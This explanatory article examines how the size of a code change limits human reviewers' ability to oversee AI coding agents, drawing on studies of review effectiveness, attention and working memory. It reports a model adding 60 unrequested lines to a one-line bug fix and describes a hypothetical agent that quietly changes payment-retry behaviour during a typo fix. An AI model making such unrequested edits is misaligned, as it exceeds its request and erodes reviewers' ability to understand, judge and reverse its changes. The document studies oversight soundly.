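# Code Review and Diff Size as a Limit on Human Oversight of AI-Written Code

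## What does a reviewer see in a diff, and what is the review for?

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a piece of software before the change becomes part of it. Most companies and open-source projects do this in some form. Until recently the author was nearly always a person. Now it is often a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to carry out a programming request. How many problems a human reviewer can catch in an agent's work depends partly on how much the agent changed.

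That amount can vary widely for the same job. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the example of a short Python function with an off-by-one bug, in which a loop or range stops one place too early or too late. Changing one line fixes the bug, and the function then passes all five of its tests. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines check the input, convert the data to a different numeric type, mask missing values and resample a curve, and this version passes the same five tests. The researchers gave the same input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the bug did not require the long repair.

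Zhu and colleagues argue that the function needed none of the extra code because the short version passes the tests. This argument is somewhat weak, since five tests can't cover everything a specification might require. How they built their examples gives a better reason. They deliberately broke working solutions, so restoring the original line brings back code they already had grounds to trust. Outside an experiment, nobody has a trusted original to compare against. The study's default request ended with "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The word "complete" arguably leaves some room for additions, but hardly enough for resampling a curve.

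A reviewer would see either repair as a diff, which shows the lines added to and removed from the existing code. An altered line normally appears twice, once as removed and once as added. Change size includes both, so the one-line repair has a size of two and GPT-5.4's has a size of 65. Some researchers instead count files or tokens (the individual words and symbols of the code). The one-line repair is also the minimal patch, the smallest edit that carries out the request correctly.

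The reviewer of the minimal patch only has to decide whether one boundary is right. The 65-line version also requires them to determine whether the new input checks reject data that another part of the program currently sends, whether masking the missing values alters a result that somebody relies on, and whether the resampled curve gives the same numbers as before. Passing the five tests settles these questions only for the inputs they use, and the reviewer still has to work out what changed, whether it is safe and how it relates to the existing code.

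Nobody asked GPT-5.4 for the extra code, and the repair works without it. This makes it an unrequested edit, which is a change that the request neither asks for nor needs. If someone asks an agent to rename a function, the agent must also change every file that calls the function by its old name, so those edits are part of the request even though it doesn't mention them. Over-editing is the wider habit of changing more code than the request needs, even if the result works.

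The size of a diff is easy to count and is a fair first guess at how much reading a change will take, but it is a poor guide to whether the agent stayed within its instructions. A request to rename a function that 200 files use produces a diff of at least 400 lines, all of them requested. Zhu and colleagues exclude new features and architectural refactoring (reorganising code without altering what it does) from their study because broad rewrites are intentional there. A small diff can still contain unrequested changes. Suppose someone asks an agent to correct a misspelt error message, and the agent also raises the number of times the program retries a failed payment from one to three. The diff is only four lines, but two of them are unrequested and might charge a customer twice. A short patch can also add branches and nesting that make the code harder to follow, which is why Zhu and colleagues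 measure complexity separately from size.

### How a change passes through review

Formal review goes back to 1976, when Michael Fagan described the code inspections in use at IBM. Inspectors prepared in advance, met in a room to go through the code line by line, and followed up on the corrections. The method found defects, but it was slow and required people to be free at the same time. Most organisations today use a lighter process. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, define the modern form as informal, based on software tools, and regular.

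Google's code review process is typical in outline. Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) describe it step by step in *Modern Code Review*. The author writes a change, then looks over the diff and the results of automatic checks. The author sends the change to one or more reviewers, who read the diff in a web browser and attach comments to particular lines. The author answers each comment by changing the code or replying. When the comments are dealt with, a reviewer approves the change and marks it "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), and the author can add it to the shared code.

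On GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, the same process runs through the pull request, a proposed change submitted for review before it is merged into the shared code. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, its page includes the author's description, the discussion, the proposal's history and the results of automated tests. The site automatically loads only the first 400 lines of each file's diff, and a single diff can hold at most 300 files and 20,000 loadable lines, according to GitHub's *Repository limits*. If a change exceeds either of those totals, the reviewer cannot see all of it on the review page.

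Most changes at Google were far smaller. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016 and found a median size of 24 lines. Fewer than a quarter of the changes had more than one reviewer, and over 80% went through at most one round of comments and corrections. Most drew no comment beyond the approval. A review is substantive if it has at least one comment written by a person; otherwise it is a silent approval. Silent approvals are hard to interpret because a reviewer who reads 24 lines carefully and finds nothing wrong can leave the same record as one who approves without reading.

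Review also needs someone with the power to reject a change, and review software does not always give anyone that power. Google requires an approval before a change goes into the codebase. CodeFlow, the review tool Microsoft's developers used, let authors submit changes without one, so any veto had to come from a team's own rules.

Information missing from the diff often matters more to a reviewer than the diff itself. Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 people at Microsoft carry out reviews, interviewed them, and then surveyed 873 programmers. The review tool, CodeFlow, showed a list of changed files, the author's description, the diff, and the comments. Reviewers' main difficulty was still understanding the change, especially why the author had made it. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one respondent said that even a small change to unfamiliar code can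 mean reading far more code than the change contains. The written description is only a partial help. One developer complained that authors describe one thing and do many more, so complaints about unrequested edits predate coding agents by years.

Reviewers at Microsoft filled gaps in their understanding by running the code, sending emails and, between 20% and 40% of the time, talking to the author in person. Talking in person helps less when an agent wrote the pull request, because the person who prompted it may not know why a given line is there. The agent can give an explanation when asked, but the reviewer then has to check that as well as the diff.

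### What the review is for

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% of programmers said their main reason for reviewing code was to find defects. Another 39% said it was to improve the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability and consistency. But of the 570 review comments Bacchelli and Bird classified, 29% proposed improvements of this kind and only 14% concerned defects. Most of those defects were small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a missed corner case. Five of the 570 comments dealt with security.

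Google's experience is similar. An early employee who introduced code review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that other developers could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a recent review, two said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable. The survey was small and its respondents chose to take part, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that review is mostly for finding bugs.

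Some of the value of review is in making software easier to maintain. Software stays in use for years, and somebody will have to change the function again, probably not the person who wrote it. Unneeded validation and duplicated logic make that work slower even if they never cause a failure. A reviewer who says "I can't follow this" gives early warning of a problem the next programmer will have.

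Review also spreads knowledge, because reviewers learn something about the part of the program being changed. Microsoft's managers valued this as a way to train "backup developers" for code that only one or two people understood. Sadowski and colleagues found some evidence of the effect in Google's records, where the number of files an engineer had edited or reviewed was clearly larger than the number they had edited. This measures exposure more than understanding, though engineers are unlikely to understand a file they have never opened.

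The remaining purpose of review is to make someone answerable. Managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to make changes "secretly" that might break the code or alter what it does. A pull request shows the team a proposed change before it takes effect and leaves a record of what changed, why, and who approved it. This matters more with agents, because an agent cannot bear responsibility the way an employee can. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of AI-era review from practitioners' blog posts and forum threads. The theory treats review as the control point where a team decides what effect a coding agent has on its software. These sources show what practitioners say about review, which may differ from what they do.

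*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. It cites the poor record of reviews on deep bugs, including a Microsoft paper's finding that code reviews "do not find bugs" of that kind. This is a strong argument about defects, but the same evidence indicates that much of the benefit of review is the understanding people gain from it, and they gain none when one machine reviews another machine's code.

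The finding that 14% of comments concern defects also doesn't show how many defects reviewers missed. A reviewer could find every bug in a change, add a dozen remarks about naming, and end up with a similar percentage.

The quantity that matters here is review effectiveness, the share of the defects present in a change that the reviewer finds. It is awkward to measure, because someone has to know how many defects were there to begin with. Many studies report defect density instead: defects found per thousand lines reviewed. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

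defect density = review effectiveness × defects present per thousand lines

Effectiveness, the share of a change's defects that the reviewer finds, and defect density, the number found per thousand lines, can move in opposite directions. Suppose a 100-line change contains four defects and the reviewer finds two. Effectiveness is 50% and defect density is 20. If a 1,000-line change contains ten defects and the reviewer finds them all, effectiveness doubles to 100% while defect density halves to 10. Someone who looked only at density would conclude that the reviewer did worse on the larger change. A fall in density as changes grow might mean that reviewers are missing more defects, or that large changes contain fewer defects per line, perhaps because much of the text is routine.

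### Whether a change works, and whether anyone can tell

Whether an agent's change works is a separate question from whether a person can tell what it does. GPT-5.4's 65-line repair passes its tests and may be entirely correct. It might even handle messy input better than the original, but a reviewer cannot confirm this without a lot of work. If an agent instead "fixed" the off-by-one bug by moving the boundary in the wrong direction, the change would be broken, but a reviewer who knows what the function should do could see the error within a minute.

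The first question is about correctness, and tests, proofs and running the program all help answer it. The second is about oversight, meaning people's ability to find out what an agent changed, judge it, and refuse or reverse it. Reading the diff helps people find out what changed and judge it, but how easily they can reverse it depends on how the agent grouped its edits. If the payment-retry edit is in the same change as the spelling correction, undoing that change also brings back the misspelling, and someone has to separate the two edits by hand to keep the correction.

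The value of small changes depends on why they help. If they are only easier for people to read, an automatic check good enough to replace human reading would remove most of the reason to care about size, at least for defects. If small changes are also more often correct, an agent should prefer them even when no person will look at the diff.

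## Do reviewers find fewer defects as a change grows?

A common rule for code review is to read no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. The numbers come from a ten-month study at Cisco that ended in May 2006. Fifty developers on three continents reviewed every change to Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software before it went into the shared code, for a total of 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear, which ran the study, also sold the review tool the developers used, so it had a commercial reason to want review to look effective, but no obvious reason to prefer one size limit to another.

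In a summary published by CM Crossroads, Smart Bear called 200 lines a good limit for a review and 400 the absolute maximum. It also advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and concluded that anyone going above 1,000 is probably not looking at the code at all. The average review at Cisco was far over the size limit, at 1,280 lines (3.2 million lines across 2,500 reviews), although a few enormous changes probably account for much of that.

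### What the Cisco numbers measure

Smart Bear based its size limit on defect density, which fell sharply once a review went above 200 lines. The company treated density as a measure of effectiveness, reasoning that if two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects has done the better job. That comparison works because both people have the same number of defects to find, but it doesn't work for two different changes, which may contain different numbers of defects.

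Suppose one reviewer finds 4 of the 5 defects in a 100-line change, and another finds 8 of the 10 defects in a 1,000-line change. The density of defects found is 40 per thousand lines in the first review and 8 in the second. Both reviewers found 80% of the defects, so the density fell fivefold because the larger change had fewer defects per line, not because its reviewer was less thorough.

Large changes may well contain fewer defects per line, since moving a file can add hundreds of lines to a diff without introducing a bug. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022), in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, manually examined a random sample of 100 unusually large pull requests. Of these, 31 were new code, 25 were major reorganisations such as moving or renaming existing code, 12 copied existing code into other versions of the software, and 8 updated outside libraries.

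The defect counts at Cisco are also less reliable than the figure of 2,500 reviews suggests. Conley, who read the full chapter, notes in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever* that the density figures are based on 300 randomly chosen reviews. Smart Bear did not fully trust the defects that developers had logged in the tool, so it counted defects from the reviewers' discussions instead. It defined a defect as any code change that would not have happened without the review, which presumably included renaming a variable.

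The sample averaged 32 defects per thousand lines, and 61% of the reviews found no defects. A small review that finds a single defect can look very productive because it covers so few lines. One defect in a 20-line change is a density of 50 defects per thousand lines. A fair comparison between small and large reviews has to include all the small reviews that found nothing.

The speed limit has a similar problem. Smart Bear told reviewers to expect about 15 defects an hour, with higher rates only in small reviews. At that rate, someone reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per 1,000 lines. At 450 lines an hour the density is 33, almost exactly the sample's average, and at 1,000 it is 15. This would explain most of another Cisco result that Conley quotes, that reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average density 87% of the time. So 450 lines an hour may just be the point where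 a smooth curve crosses the average, rather than the speed at which reviewers stop paying attention. The advice to slow down still makes sense, because a reviewer who finds defects at a steady rate will find more by spending longer on the same code.

Smart Bear also noticed that in about 15% of reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change to the reviewers. Defect density in these reviews was never above 30 and was most often zero. Writing the notes may have led authors to find and fix their own mistakes before review. Or the notes may have led reviewers to check only that the code did what the author said, without asking whether it should.

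Smart Bear read 300 of the annotated reviews and settled on the first explanation, since reviewers often argued with the notes or raised questions about other parts of the code. Conley leaned towards the second and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines, which Smart Bear did not report. We can't tell from defect density which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many defects remained in the annotated changes. This uncertainty is more worrying with a coding agent, which can attach fluent notes to every change without checking its work as it writes them.

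### An experiment with a known number of defects

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) added realistic defects to three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, so that they would know how many there were to find. The changes already contained a few defects. Some of the defects were easy to spot, such as a misspelt message, and others were hard, such as a variable that a complicated algorithm failed to update. The researchers asked programmers to review all three changes in a web browser, with the old and new code side by side, and to look only for mistakes that would make the program behave wrongly.

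Fifty people finished the experiment, 46 of them professional developers. They spent a median of 84 minutes on it. None had contributed to jEdit. They had a mild incentive to try hard, because only the more efficient half were eligible for a cash lottery.

The small change let users rearrange columns in the editor's file browser. One of the two larger changes extended the search feature, and the other moved various file operations to a new programming interface. Each of the larger changes touched seven files, close to the median for commercial reviews, so neither was unusually large. The researchers measured length by counting the lines displayed in the new version of the code, which included a few unchanged lines around each edit but no deleted lines. Other studies measure change size somewhat differently.

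On average, participants found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the larger ones. The densities in the table below are per thousand displayed lines and are derived from Baum and colleagues' results.

| Change | Lines displayed | Defects present | Average number found | Effectiveness | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File browser columns | 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 57 |
| Search feature | 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 15 |
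| File operations | 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 6 |

From the shortest change to the longest, density fell by almost 90% while effectiveness fell by about 40%. Between the two larger changes, density more than halved and effectiveness stayed the same. Someone who recorded only density, as Smart Bear did, would have been right that effectiveness declined but would have greatly overstated the drop.

Participants did find about twice as many defects in each of the larger changes as in the small one, but they also missed about six in each larger change, compared with about one in the small one. This may explain an apparent conflict with earlier work by Rigby and colleagues on open-source projects, where reviewers found more defects in larger changes. Baum and colleagues suggest that larger changes contain more defects, and that reviewers find more of them in total but a smaller share.

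The averages depend on which defects the researchers planted. If the three in the small change happened to be easy to find, the gap would have little to do with size. For a fairer comparison, Baum and colleagues looked at one mistake, passing two arguments to a function in the wrong order. In the small change, a function expects a column's old position followed by its new one, but the code that calls it supplies them in reverse. This is a delocalized defect, meaning that a reviewer can notice it only by combining information from separate parts of the code, in this case by comparing the call with the function's definition elsewhere in the diff.

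In the small change, 38 of the 50 participants (76%) caught the swapped arguments. The 490-line change contained two mistakes of the same kind. Of the 25 people who reviewed it before the other large change, 9 (36%) caught one and 8 (32%) caught the other. Ten of those 25 caught the swap in the small change but missed the more frequently caught mistake in the large change, and nobody did the reverse.

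The experiment's main weakness is that the small change always came first, because it doubled as a warm-up. Tiredness could explain some of the drop, and participants did hurry towards the end, spending an average of 30 minutes on the first large review and 21 on the second. But tiredness doesn't fit the detection rates very well, because people who reviewed the 490-line change last caught its two swaps 40% and 32% of the time, no worse than those who reviewed it earlier. Practice should also have helped in the later reviews, since participants had already seen some of the code and got used to the tool.

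Another 37 participants left during the large reviews. On average, they had less reviewing practice and had done worse on the small change than the 50 who stayed. Those 50 were probably better and more motivated than programmers in general, and Baum and colleagues expect that a more representative group would have shown a stronger effect.

It's harder to judge how much the unfamiliar code affected the results. A reviewer who has worked on a program for years might cope with 490 lines much better than a stranger, and can normally ask the author questions, which participants could not do. The code was also unusually bad. One participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Reviewers who keep finding defects have a reason to keep looking, which most reviews at work don't give them.

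The three changes differed in content as well as length. A cleaner test would give some reviewers a whole change and others the same change in pieces. Di Biase and colleagues (2019) ran such an experiment in *The effects of change decomposition on code review* and found that splitting a change led reviewers to raise fewer false alarms.

### Evidence from working projects

Studies of ordinary reviews avoid the artificial setting, but nobody knows how many defects were in the code, so researchers must measure something else. Dos Santos and Nunes published one such study in 2017 and extended it in *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development* (2018). They analysed 8,329 reviews from a company that makes an operating system for routers and switches. The data covered 72 weeks and 201 developers in four cities.

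A smaller proportion of invited reviewers responded as patches got larger, with the main difference between patches of up to 600 lines and larger ones. Reviewers also left fewer comments per 100 lines as patches grew, until the rate levelled off at around 600 lines.

Comments per 100 lines has the same flaw as defect density, made worse here because dos Santos and Nunes counted votes as comments. Every change needed an approval from the person responsible for that part of the software, so a 10-line patch with one approval and no discussion has ten comments per 100 lines. A 1,000-line patch would need 100 comments to match it. The response rate is better evidence because it doesn't automatically fall as patches get longer. Dos Santos and Nunes think large patches may intimidate invited reviewers.

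Large patches also spent surprisingly little extra time in review. Those of 601 to 800 lines took about twice as long on average as those of 61 to 80 lines, despite being ten times the size. Dos Santos and Nunes counted the days from submission to the last approval, which is probably a poor guide to reading time because a patch can wait for days without anyone opening it. If reading time did increase in the same proportion, reviewers spent about a fifth as long on each line of the larger patches.

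Bosu, Greiler and Bird analysed 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects for *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015). They found that the more files a change contains, the smaller the share of comments that are useful to its author. The effect seems modest. According to dos Santos and Nunes, the share in some of the projects was 10% lower for changes to 40 files than for changes to one. Turzo and Bosu found a similar association with the number of lines added or modified.

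However, reviewers can write less useful comments and still find just as many defects. Someone reviewing a 40-file change may need to ask more questions just to understand it. Those questions do little for the author, even if the reviewer goes on to catch every bug.

### Are the smallest changes the safest?

The results so far suggest that risk should rise steadily with size, but Rahman, Codabux and Roy (September 2026) found a different pattern in *Does Order Matter?*. They collected 330,343 merged pull requests from 182 open-source projects in five programming languages, each with at least one reviewer and at least two changed files. They mainly studied whether a file's place in the list affects how well people review it, but they also compared pull requests with different numbers of files.

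Rahman and colleagues used each project's later history to estimate which files had left review with a defect. For every file in a pull request, they found the next pull request that changed the same file. If that pull request was a bug fix and the fix touched the file, they assumed the earlier review had missed something and called the file "latent buggy". They identified bug fixes by looking for words such as "bug", "fix" or "crash" in the programmers' descriptions of their edits. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 384 descriptions and agreed with the labels more than 96% of the time.

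By this measure, over 60% of the files in pull requests of two or three files were latent buggy. The rate was 35.1% for those with ten files and rose to over 59% for those with 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small pull request may give reviewers too little context to judge it, while a very large one gives them too much to read. They did not test this explanation, and they don't recommend ten files as a target.

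The bug measure is the weakest part of the study. It classed 57% of the files as latent buggy, which is a lot for code that had passed review in mature projects. The check on the labels shows that the fixes were real, but not that the preceding review should have caught the problem. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that a fix may repair a defect that is years old or respond to a new requirement. They did not control for how complex a file is or how much it changes, both of which predict bugs regardless of review. Small pull requests may often be repairs to troublesome code, which tends to need repairing again.

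The rates are also per file, so even at face value they imply that approving a larger pull request lets through many more files that will soon need a fix. A three-file pull request at 60% contains about two such files, while a 20-file pull request at 59% contains about twelve.

Counting files instead of lines makes the results still harder to interpret, since a two-file pull request might alter five lines or 5,000. Rahman and colleagues also left out 75,923 pull requests that changed only one file, because file order can't be studied with a single file. Most one-line repairs, like the off-by-one fix that Zhu and colleagues used as their example, would be in that group, so the study provides little evidence about the smallest changes.

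The association between size and later fixes was weak, at 0.095 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. With more than 750,000 files, even a very faint pattern is statistically significant.

The results on comments agree better with the other studies. Each additional file in a pull request reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so those odds were roughly four fifths lower in a pull request with 20 files than in one with 2. However, files that later needed a bug fix had been slightly more likely to receive comments, perhaps because reviewers could tell that the code was risky without finding the actual defect.

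### Is there a safe size?

Teams also want small changes because they expect them to get through review faster. Kudrjavets and colleagues tested this on 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects and found a correlation of 0.26 between a pull request's size and the time it took to merge. They concluded that the two are unrelated, and reached the same conclusion from a smaller set of reviews on two other platforms. "Unrelated" is slightly too strong, since larger changes did tend to take longer, but size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how pull requests rank by merge time.

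This weakens the idea that reviewers make up for the length of a change by spending proportionately longer on it. But it doesn't measure how many defects they found. A large change that merges quickly may have had a careless reviewer, or a careful one who happened to be available.

Guidelines disagree about what counts as small. Kudrjavets and colleagues quote advice to Linux contributors to keep a patch under 100 lines, while Google's guidance treats 100 lines as reasonable and 1,000 as too large. Kudrjavets and Rastogi asked 75 programmers for the largest review they would accept (*Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, 2023), and the median answer was 800 lines, twice Smart Bear's absolute maximum. But the size people will accept is weak evidence of how many defects they would catch. Most changes written by people are well below the higher limits. In the GitHub data, the median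 pull request was 22 lines long, and 90% were no longer than 381.

The experiment by Baum and colleagues allows a rough check on Smart Bear's limits, though the researchers did not design it for that. The search change, at 233 displayed lines, was within the permitted range, and the file operations change, at 490, was over the maximum. Participants reviewed the first at about 520 lines an hour and the second at about 1,230, a speed at which Smart Bear assumed nobody is really reading. Yet they found 35% of the defects in each change.

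This is probably because much of the longer change was moved code, while the shorter one had more complicated logic, a difference that line counts don't measure. Effectiveness had already fallen from 59% to 35% by 233 lines, so a reviewer who followed Smart Bear's advice could still have missed most of the defects.

It is therefore reasonably well established that reviewers find a smaller share of the defects in larger changes. The evidence comes mainly from this one experiment, with some indirect support from working projects. No study has found a number of lines that is safe for every team and every kind of code. A team that wants its own limit could plant defects in changes of different lengths and see how many its reviewers catch.

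## Why do reviewers miss more in large changes?

Reviewers might miss more in a large change because they spend too little time on each line, can't hold enough of the code in mind, get tired, or stop trying as hard. The remedy depends on the cause. More time should help a reviewer who is rushed, but it may not help one who has forgotten the first file by the time they reach the seventh. The causes also overlap, since a tired or bored reviewer is likely to read faster.

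### Time per line

Participants in the jEdit experiment could spend as long as they liked on each change. The table below, derived from the averages that Baum and colleagues report, shows how long participants took and separates delocalized defects, such as swapped arguments, from the rest.

| Change | Lines displayed | Minutes spent | Seconds per line | Delocalized defects found | Other defects found |
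|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File browser columns | 31 | 8.5 | 16 | 76% | 50% |
| Search feature | 233 | 26.9 | 7 | 21% | 41% |
| File operations | 490 | 23.9 | 3 | 35% | 35% |

The longest change had 16 times as many lines as the shortest, but participants spent less than three times as long reviewing it. Of everything the researchers measured, review time best predicted how many defects a participant found, and each extra 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect. That doesn't prove that slowing down helps, because careful people may both read slowly and find more defects.

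Kemerer and Paulk (2009) addressed part of this problem in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*. They analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246 in number, by developers who reviewed their own code and recorded their time and defects. Reading speed affected the share of defects removed even after Kemerer and Paulk controlled for developer ability. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. This is roughly consistent with the jEdit participants, who read the small change at about 220 lines an hour and found 59%.

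*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports a bigger contrast. At one organization, programmers reviewing their own code at over 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while peer inspections at a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. Some of that gap may come from who reviewed the code as well as how fast, since a colleague can notice things that the author has stopped seeing.

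The steady hourly rate of finding errors that Smart Bear told reviewers to expect also appears in older inspection records. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) quotes figures from Russell, whose inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour and in 0.8% when they read 750. That is roughly six errors an hour at either speed. These percentages are again densities of errors found, so they don't show what share of the errors present the inspectors caught.

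Participants read the search change at less than half the speed of the file operations change but still found a smaller share of its delocalized defects, so time per line can't fully explain why reviewers miss more in large changes.

### Working memory

Working memory is the short-term store people use during a task. A reviewer who sees a function call has to remember the order of its arguments until they reach the function's definition, or else scroll back and forth. In a large change, there may be more code to read between the call and the definition.

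At the end of the experiment, 45 of the 50 participants took a memory test in which they remembered a series of letters while solving arithmetic problems. Their scores correlated with the number of delocalized defects they had found, with a Kendall's tau of 0.24. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from -1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. A tau of 0.24 means that, leaving ties aside, the participant with the better memory score in a random pair also found more delocalized defects a bit over 60% of the time. For all other defects, tau was -0.01, which is practically no association.

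This correlation is modest, and many people with high scores still missed the delocalized defects. The true correlation might be stronger, because the median score was 45 out of 50, which leaves little room to tell the best participants apart.

The detection rates in the table also fit a memory explanation. Participants found 76% of the delocalized defects in the small change, but an average of only 27% in the two large changes. For other defects, the rate fell only from 50% to 38%. However, the small change contained just one delocalized defect, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how easy that defect was to find. Skimming could also explain the drop, since a reviewer who skims would fail to compare distant pieces of code, however good their memory.

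Baum and colleagues tested whether large changes overload reviewers' working memory. If they do, performance should drop more from small changes to large ones among people with less working memory. The researchers found no significant difference, so they could not tell whether participants had tried hard and been overwhelmed or had put in less effort than the task needed. With 45 people and scores bunched near the top, they could easily have missed a moderate difference, so overload may still be the explanation.

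### Attention to later files

Review tools usually list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects and found that earlier files received more comments than later ones. This held after they controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting, and whether the file contained tests.

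Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, a blog post reanalysing the same data, puts the decline at about 16% for each successive file. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in a company's reviews of the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA. The correlation was weak, at -0.12, compared with -0.20 in the open-source projects.

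Comments are only a rough guide to attention, so Fregnan and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They didn't tell the participants that they had planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and they swapped those two files for about half the participants.

One defect was a missed corner case. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code left out level 2. Of the 56 people who saw this file first, 34 (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of the 50 (36%) who saw it last. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, where the odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who missed it. The probability of finding it fell by about 41%.

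The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program double the shipping cost to the UK. 52% of participants found it when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Fregnan and colleagues think the two defects may demand different amounts of effort. Many programmers have learned to look for a missing "break" and can spot one without understanding the rest of the code, whereas finding the discount error requires reading the documentation and checking the condition against it. The documentation was directly above the code, so participants did not have to remember anything from earlier files to find the discount error. It seems likely that those who missed it were reading less carefully by the last file.

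The screen recordings support this. The first file was visible for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. But 73% of participants said afterwards that the position of the discount error had not affected whether they found it.

Position still had only a minor influence compared with other differences between participants. Shape of Code's model of the experiment explained almost none of the variation in who found what. Everyone also reviewed a change of the same length, so the experiment is evidence of uneven attention within a change rather than of the effect of size. It does suggest that unrequested edits could do harm by moving the requested fix down the list of files. If an agent also tidies up several files that come earlier in the alphabet, the file with the fix may get a less careful reading.

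### Fatigue and motivation

The longer people do a task that demands sustained attention, the worse they generally get at it. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years of research, according to Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*. The leading theory is that attention is a limited resource that runs down. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes a rival theory, that the decline comes from mind-wandering. Baum and colleagues could not settle a similar question about reviewers, whether they run out of capacity or stop applying it.

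A code reviewer can choose when to stop, unlike someone watching a radar screen. Participants in the jEdit experiment found about seven defects an hour in their first large review and nearly nine in their second, on which they spent less time. They may have stopped sooner because they were tired, but they did not find defects more slowly. Practice may have hidden some loss of sharpness, though.

Fatigue also explains little of the size effect, since detection had already dropped in the first large review, which reviewers began after spending an average of less than ten minutes on the small change. The number of defects they found had little connection with how many hours they had already worked that day or how tired they felt beforehand. There is little research on fatigue in code review specifically. *Towards debiasing code review support* (2024) proposes remedies for reviewers worn out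 by too many decisions, but it relies on assumptions about how they behave instead of measuring it.

Motivation may matter more. Some participants did the experiment at their company, one at a time in a quiet room, and they shortened their second large review less than online participants did. Baum and colleagues read this as a sign of less fatigue and more motivation.

A reviewer's effort could also decline when problems are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to the paper's title, intrinsic motivation reduces this effect. Reading code is a very different task, but a reviewer going through hundreds of harmless lines also rarely finds what they are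 looking for.

Working developers report all of these pressures at once. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, asking each question of only some of them. Compared with the time before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that review drained them more and 53% that they had less patience and focus for it. Of those asked, 42% felt pressure to review faster more often than before, and 13% felt it less often. Reviews less thorough than the developer wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry wanted an approval rather than a review.

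The causes are hard to separate using these answers, because the changes to review had grown in both number and size. People may also misjudge what affects them, as most of Fregnan and colleagues' participants apparently did.

The best-supported explanation is that reviewers spend less time on each line of a large change. Fatigue and low motivation probably have much of their effect by reducing that time. Limited working memory also seems to make delocalized defects harder to find. It is still unclear why reviewers don't give large changes proportionately more time.

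### A simple model of attention

The following model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Suppose a reviewer has a fixed amount of attention and spreads it evenly over a change of n lines, so that each line gets 1/n of the total. Suppose also that every extra moment spent on a faulty line has the same chance of revealing the defect, provided the reviewer hasn't already seen it. The chance of missing the defect then shrinks exponentially as the line gets more attention, and the chance of finding it is:

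chance of finding a given defect = 1 - exp(-40/n)

The 40 stands for how much the reviewer can do in the time available. At this value, a reviewer finds 63% of the defects in a 40-line change.

If someone asks an agent for a fix and it produces a 20-line change with one defect, the reviewer has an 86% chance of finding it. If the agent also adds 60 unrequested lines, the change grows to 80 lines, and the chance of finding the same defect with the same effort falls to 39%.

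Doubling the review time brings the chance back up only to 63%. Restoring it to 86% takes four times as long, so a ten-minute review becomes a 40-minute one. The increase is fourfold because the change is four times as long, regardless of the choice of 40.

Reviewers are more likely to miss delocalized defects. If a reviewer has to notice two separate lines, and the chances of noticing each are independent, the chance of finding the defect is the square of the chance of noticing one line. It falls from 75% in the 20-line change to 15% in the 80-line one.

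The jEdit results allow a rough test of the model. If we fit it to the small change, where participants spent 16 seconds per line and found 59% of the defects, it predicts 31% for the search change, close to the actual 35%. For the file operations change, which has many lines of moved code, it predicts 15%, but participants again found 35%.

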